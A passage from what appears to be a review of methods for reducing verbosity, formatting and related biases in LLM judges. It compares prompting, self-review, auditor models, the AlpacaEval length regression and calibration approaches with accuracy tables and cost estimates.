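| Verbosity | gpt-oss-120b | .950 | .944 | .958 | .972 |
| Verbosity | Gemma 4 26B | .764 | .754 | .916 | .894 |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | .976 | .968 | .984 | .950 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | .952 | .946 | .972 | .940 |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | .912 | .908 | .956 | .886 |

The judge's own review beat both the standard prompt and the warning in all six rows. Three of its gains over the standard prompt are statistically significant (McNemar's test, p ≤ 0.01) even if the review spoiled as many correct verdicts as the totals allow. These are the large gains on verbosity for Claude and Gemma, and Gemma's gain on formatting. For gpt-oss-120b on formatting, p could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.14, depending on how many correct verdicts the review spoiled. The other two gains are only 4 items each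 and could easily be noise.

Across all seven biases, the review beat the warning in 15 of 21 comparisons. The main exception was authority bias, where the warning was better for every judge. The review also lowered gpt-oss-120b's order consistency from .800 to .782, while the warning raised it to .839.

### Why the review helped with length

The review may work simply because the model thinks about the maths for longer. To test whether naming the bias matters, Yin and colleagues also had Claude look for "any systematic bias", without saying which. Claude got 470 verbosity items right with no review, 474 with this generic review and 493 when the review named verbosity bias. The generic review also involved step-by-step reasoning, but it produced only 4 of the 23 extra correct verdicts. When Claude received definitions of all seven biases, without being told which one applied, it got 489 right.

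Yin and colleagues conclude that a general self-critique is nearly as effective as one that names the bias. That holds for some biases, such as position and sentiment, but not for verbosity, so a self-critique meant to correct verbosity bias should probably name it.

However, the long answer is always wrong in the verbosity items, so a reviewer told about the bias could do well just by rejecting long answers. Gemma didn't reject all of them, since it still made 42 errors after the review. But the experiment can't show how many correct verdicts the review would overturn on ordinary data. That limitation matters more for the review than for the warning, because the review changed far more verdicts.

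### A separate model as the reviewer

Review by RBD-8B improved all three judges' accuracy on verbosity, and for gpt-oss-120b it did better than the judge's own review. On formatting, it made all three judges less accurate than they were with no review. Across the three biases that RBD-8B wasn't trained on, accuracy fell in 5 of 9 cases.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation. But the largest loss was on position bias, which the training did cover. Gemma's order consistency fell from .837 to .604. The critic may have learned to recognise position bias in the training judges' verdicts but not in Gemma's.

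Reviewers can be general-purpose models as well as specialised critics. In *Chain-of-Models* (July 2026), Wang and colleagues had general-purpose models check Qwen2.5-72B's work on multiple-choice exam questions with a misleading cue added to the prompt. The auditor reads the first model's full reasoning and answer, then gives its own answer. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions per cue for some of the models.

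| Model or chain | Majority opinion | Expert support | Irrelevant detail | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | .830 | .665 | .955 | .655 |
| Qwen, then GPT-4o | .887 | .828 | .940 | .640 |
| Qwen, then GLM-5 | .575 | .715 | .930 | .890 |
| Qwen, then Kimi-K2.5 | .400 | .500 | .805 | .715 |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | .875 | .820 | .970 | .880 |

GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the cues and GLM-5 for the fourth, where the user states an opinion. A bad choice of auditor was much worse than no audit. Kimi-K2.5 was very resistant to the cues when it answered alone, but reading Qwen's reasoning first evidently misled it, and its accuracy on majority opinion fell from .875 to .400.

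Wang and colleagues then chose the auditor separately for each cue, using half the questions to choose and the other half to test. This gave an average accuracy of .884, against .824 with GPT-4o as the auditor every time and .805 with no audit. But Kimi-K2.5 alone averages .886 across the four columns, with one call instead of two. The sets of questions differ slightly, so the two figures are best treated as equal. Auditing is useful when a team can't replace its judge, which is the case Wang and colleagues have in mind, but a team that can might do just as well by switching models.

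The study didn't test length or formatting, so the best auditor for those is unknown. However, the results on the verbosity items also suggest that switching models can help more than adding calls. With the standard prompt and a single call, gpt-oss-120b scored .950, while Gemma scored .916 with three calls.

### Rubrics, reasoning and swapping the answers

Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges, but did not test a debiasing instruction on its own. The most successful strategy on MT-Bench combined three of the others. The judge scores both answers on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and reasons step by step before giving a verdict. It does this twice, with the answers in both orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts differ.

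The table shows how often, in percent, each judge matched the human verdict on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and chose the right answer on about 200 pairs from LLMBar. "Reasoning" means step-by-step reasoning alone, with one call.

| Judge | MT-Bench: minimal prompt | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: minimal prompt | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
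| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy added 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. GPT-4o gained 0.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.5, and neither change is distinguishable from zero.

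According to the paper's abstract, three gains survive correction for multiple testing, but according to its discussion, two do. With 20 comparisons, about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so Soumik uses the Holm-Bonferroni method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0025, the next below 0.0026, the third below 0.0028 and so on. The combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash pass with either of the paper's two tests. The third gain, Claude's from reasoning alone, passes with a mixed-effects regression (p = 0.0009) but not with McNemar's test (p = 0.004). Llama's gain from the combined strategy doesn't pass with either test.

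### Higher agreement with the bias still there

These gains measure agreement with people, and a judge can agree with people more often without becoming less biased. On the padded pairs, the combined strategy moved both judges with solid gains in agreement towards longer answers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash going from +0.24 to +0.36. Claude's preference for markdown also rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73. Reasoning alone reduced it to +0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.76 to +0.60.

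Some of the agreement may come from ties. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 17 times with the minimal prompt and 65 times with the combined strategy. Each extra tie counts as correct if people also saw a tie, regardless of any length bias in the judge. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro declared 50 more of them with no improvement in agreement, and Claude improved while declaring fewer.

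On LLMBar, where every tie counts as an error, the combined strategy lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points for three of the five judges. Reasoning alone lowered no judge's accuracy and raised Claude's by 13 points. On MT-Bench, it was also slightly better than the minimal prompt for every judge, so it looks like the safer of the two when the type of question varies. But it too moved most judges towards longer answers on the padded pairs, so it doesn't fix verbosity bias.

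### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Statistical correction leaves both the prompt and the verdicts unchanged. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the verdicts in AlpacaEval, which compares each model $m$ with a fixed baseline $b$ on 805 instructions. The probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to instruction $x$ is

$$P = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

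where $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The terms have the following meanings:

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer matters less and less.
- $\phi_m$ is the weight of length in comparisons with this model.
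- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline.

To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta\ell$ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \times \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\; \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

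Suppose a model's answers are exactly as good as the baseline's but longer, and the length term is 0.6 for every instruction. The model then wins about 65% of its comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

Correcting verdicts with a regression solves two problems with instructing the judge to ignore length. It defines "ignore length" as giving the verdict that the regression predicts for two answers of equal length. It also estimates the size of the correction from the judge's actual verdicts, so nobody has to guess how strongly to word a prompt. The regression still can't separate padding from useful detail, because it uses only the length of the answers.

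### How well the length correction works

Dubois and colleagues asked several models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to see how easily a model could raise its win rate by writing more. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction, and only from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

This was the most favourable case. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. This change understates the improvement because the corrected win rates are closer to 50%, where the same shift in the regression moves the win rate by more points. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

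The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase has a p-value of 0.07, so it's good but not conclusive evidence that the corrected ranking is closer to the human one. A simpler correction, which divides the win rate by a function of the length difference, gave a correlation of 0.96.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. Short answers would then usually lose, and the regression would attribute those losses to length rather than quality. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

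### Measuring the bias by editing answers

The abstract of *Auditing the Judge* describes a newer method, HuB-J, that estimates the size of a bias and corrects for it without retraining the judge. The method first looks for features that explain why LLM judges disagree with people. It then takes cases where the judge and people agreed, edits the answers to add or change a feature, and measures how the judge's decisions shift. Finally, it uses a regression to subtract the estimated effect from the judge's verdicts.

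*GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, an EconoTimes news report from 30 November 2026, covers a study by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University. They started with 1,830 cases from five datasets in which human and model judgments clearly differed. In separate tests, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts, and rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4%. The average for list rewrites across the judges was 28.6%. A professional tone reversed 15.4% of verdicts on average.

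Some of these reversals may not be bias, since some verdicts change even between identical runs. A longer version may also actually be better or worse, though the researchers measured the effects on pairs where people had a known preference.

The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias. If that share also applied to length, about 25 of every 100 GPT-4o verdicts would still be reversed after the correction. This is a useful improvement for a method that needs no retraining, but most of the bias remains. The researchers apparently corrected individual decisions, which is harder than correcting a model's average win rate over 805 instructions because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

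### Correcting the judge's confidence

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) treats bias as misplaced confidence. In a group of pairs, a judge might be 80% confident in the longer answer when people choose it only 65% of the time. Multicalibration adjusts the judge's confidence to match the human rate within many such groups at once, at each level of confidence. If the adjusted confidence falls below 50%, the verdict switches to the other answer.

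The method, CaLLM, learns the adjustments from pairs with human labels. It can find groups itself from a numerical representation of how the two answers differ. On five datasets, with a 30-billion-parameter open-weight judge, it cut the error associated with length by a median of about 60%. None of the five baselines, which included a version of the AlpacaEval regression, cut it by more than about 22%. When the researchers also specified which answer was longer, the remaining error fell by another 32% on average. Accuracy in predicting human choices rose by about 4.6 points over the uncorrected judge.

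This is the best result for a statistical method on shared data, though human labels gave CaLLM an advantage over those five baselines. It also beat simpler calibration methods that had the same labels. CaLLM targets human preference, so if the labellers liked padding, the corrected judge's scores will favour it too. Results were weaker on the smaller datasets, such as the 709 pairs from MT-Bench. The comparison didn't include a debiasing instruction.

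### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Calls per verdict | Labels or other data |
|---|---|---|
| Debiasing instruction | 1 | None |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1, with a longer output | None |
| Combined strategy (Soumik) | 2 | None |
| Second-pass review | 3 | None, but naming the bias helps |
| Fine-tuned critic | 3, one of them to the critic | Labelled examples of biased verdicts |
| Auditor chosen for each bias | 2 | Questions with known answers, to choose the auditor |
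| AlpacaEval regression | 1 | Many verdicts per model and the length of each answer |
| HuB-J | 1, plus the edited answers | Human preferences |
| Multicalibration | 1 | Human preferences, preferably thousands |

A second pass is slower but not necessarily expensive. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report, 10,000 single verdicts cost about $3 to $73, and three calls for each would cost about $9 to $218. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because the reviewer writes out its reasoning. Yin and colleagues point out that the judge can save computation by caching text it has already processed. But a cache usually covers only the beginning of a prompt, and Yin and colleagues' three prompts begin differently, so a user would have to move the question and answers to the front to benefit.

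Reviewing only the suspicious verdicts, those for the longer answer, would save many more calls. On the verbosity items, Claude chose the long answer 30 times in 500, so this would take 560 calls instead of 1,500. But on ordinary questions it would introduce a new bias, because the reviews could only move verdicts towards shorter answers. A fairer way to save calls would be to review a verdict whenever the answers differ a lot in length, whichever one won.

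The AlpacaEval regression needs no human labels or extra calls, but it does need a batch of verdicts before it can correct any of them. It therefore suits leaderboards better than products that must act on each verdict immediately. It can also correct only for features that a program can measure. Words and headings are easy to count, but scoring confident tone would require another model, which could have biases too. An instruction can name any feature, including one that nobody knows how to measure.
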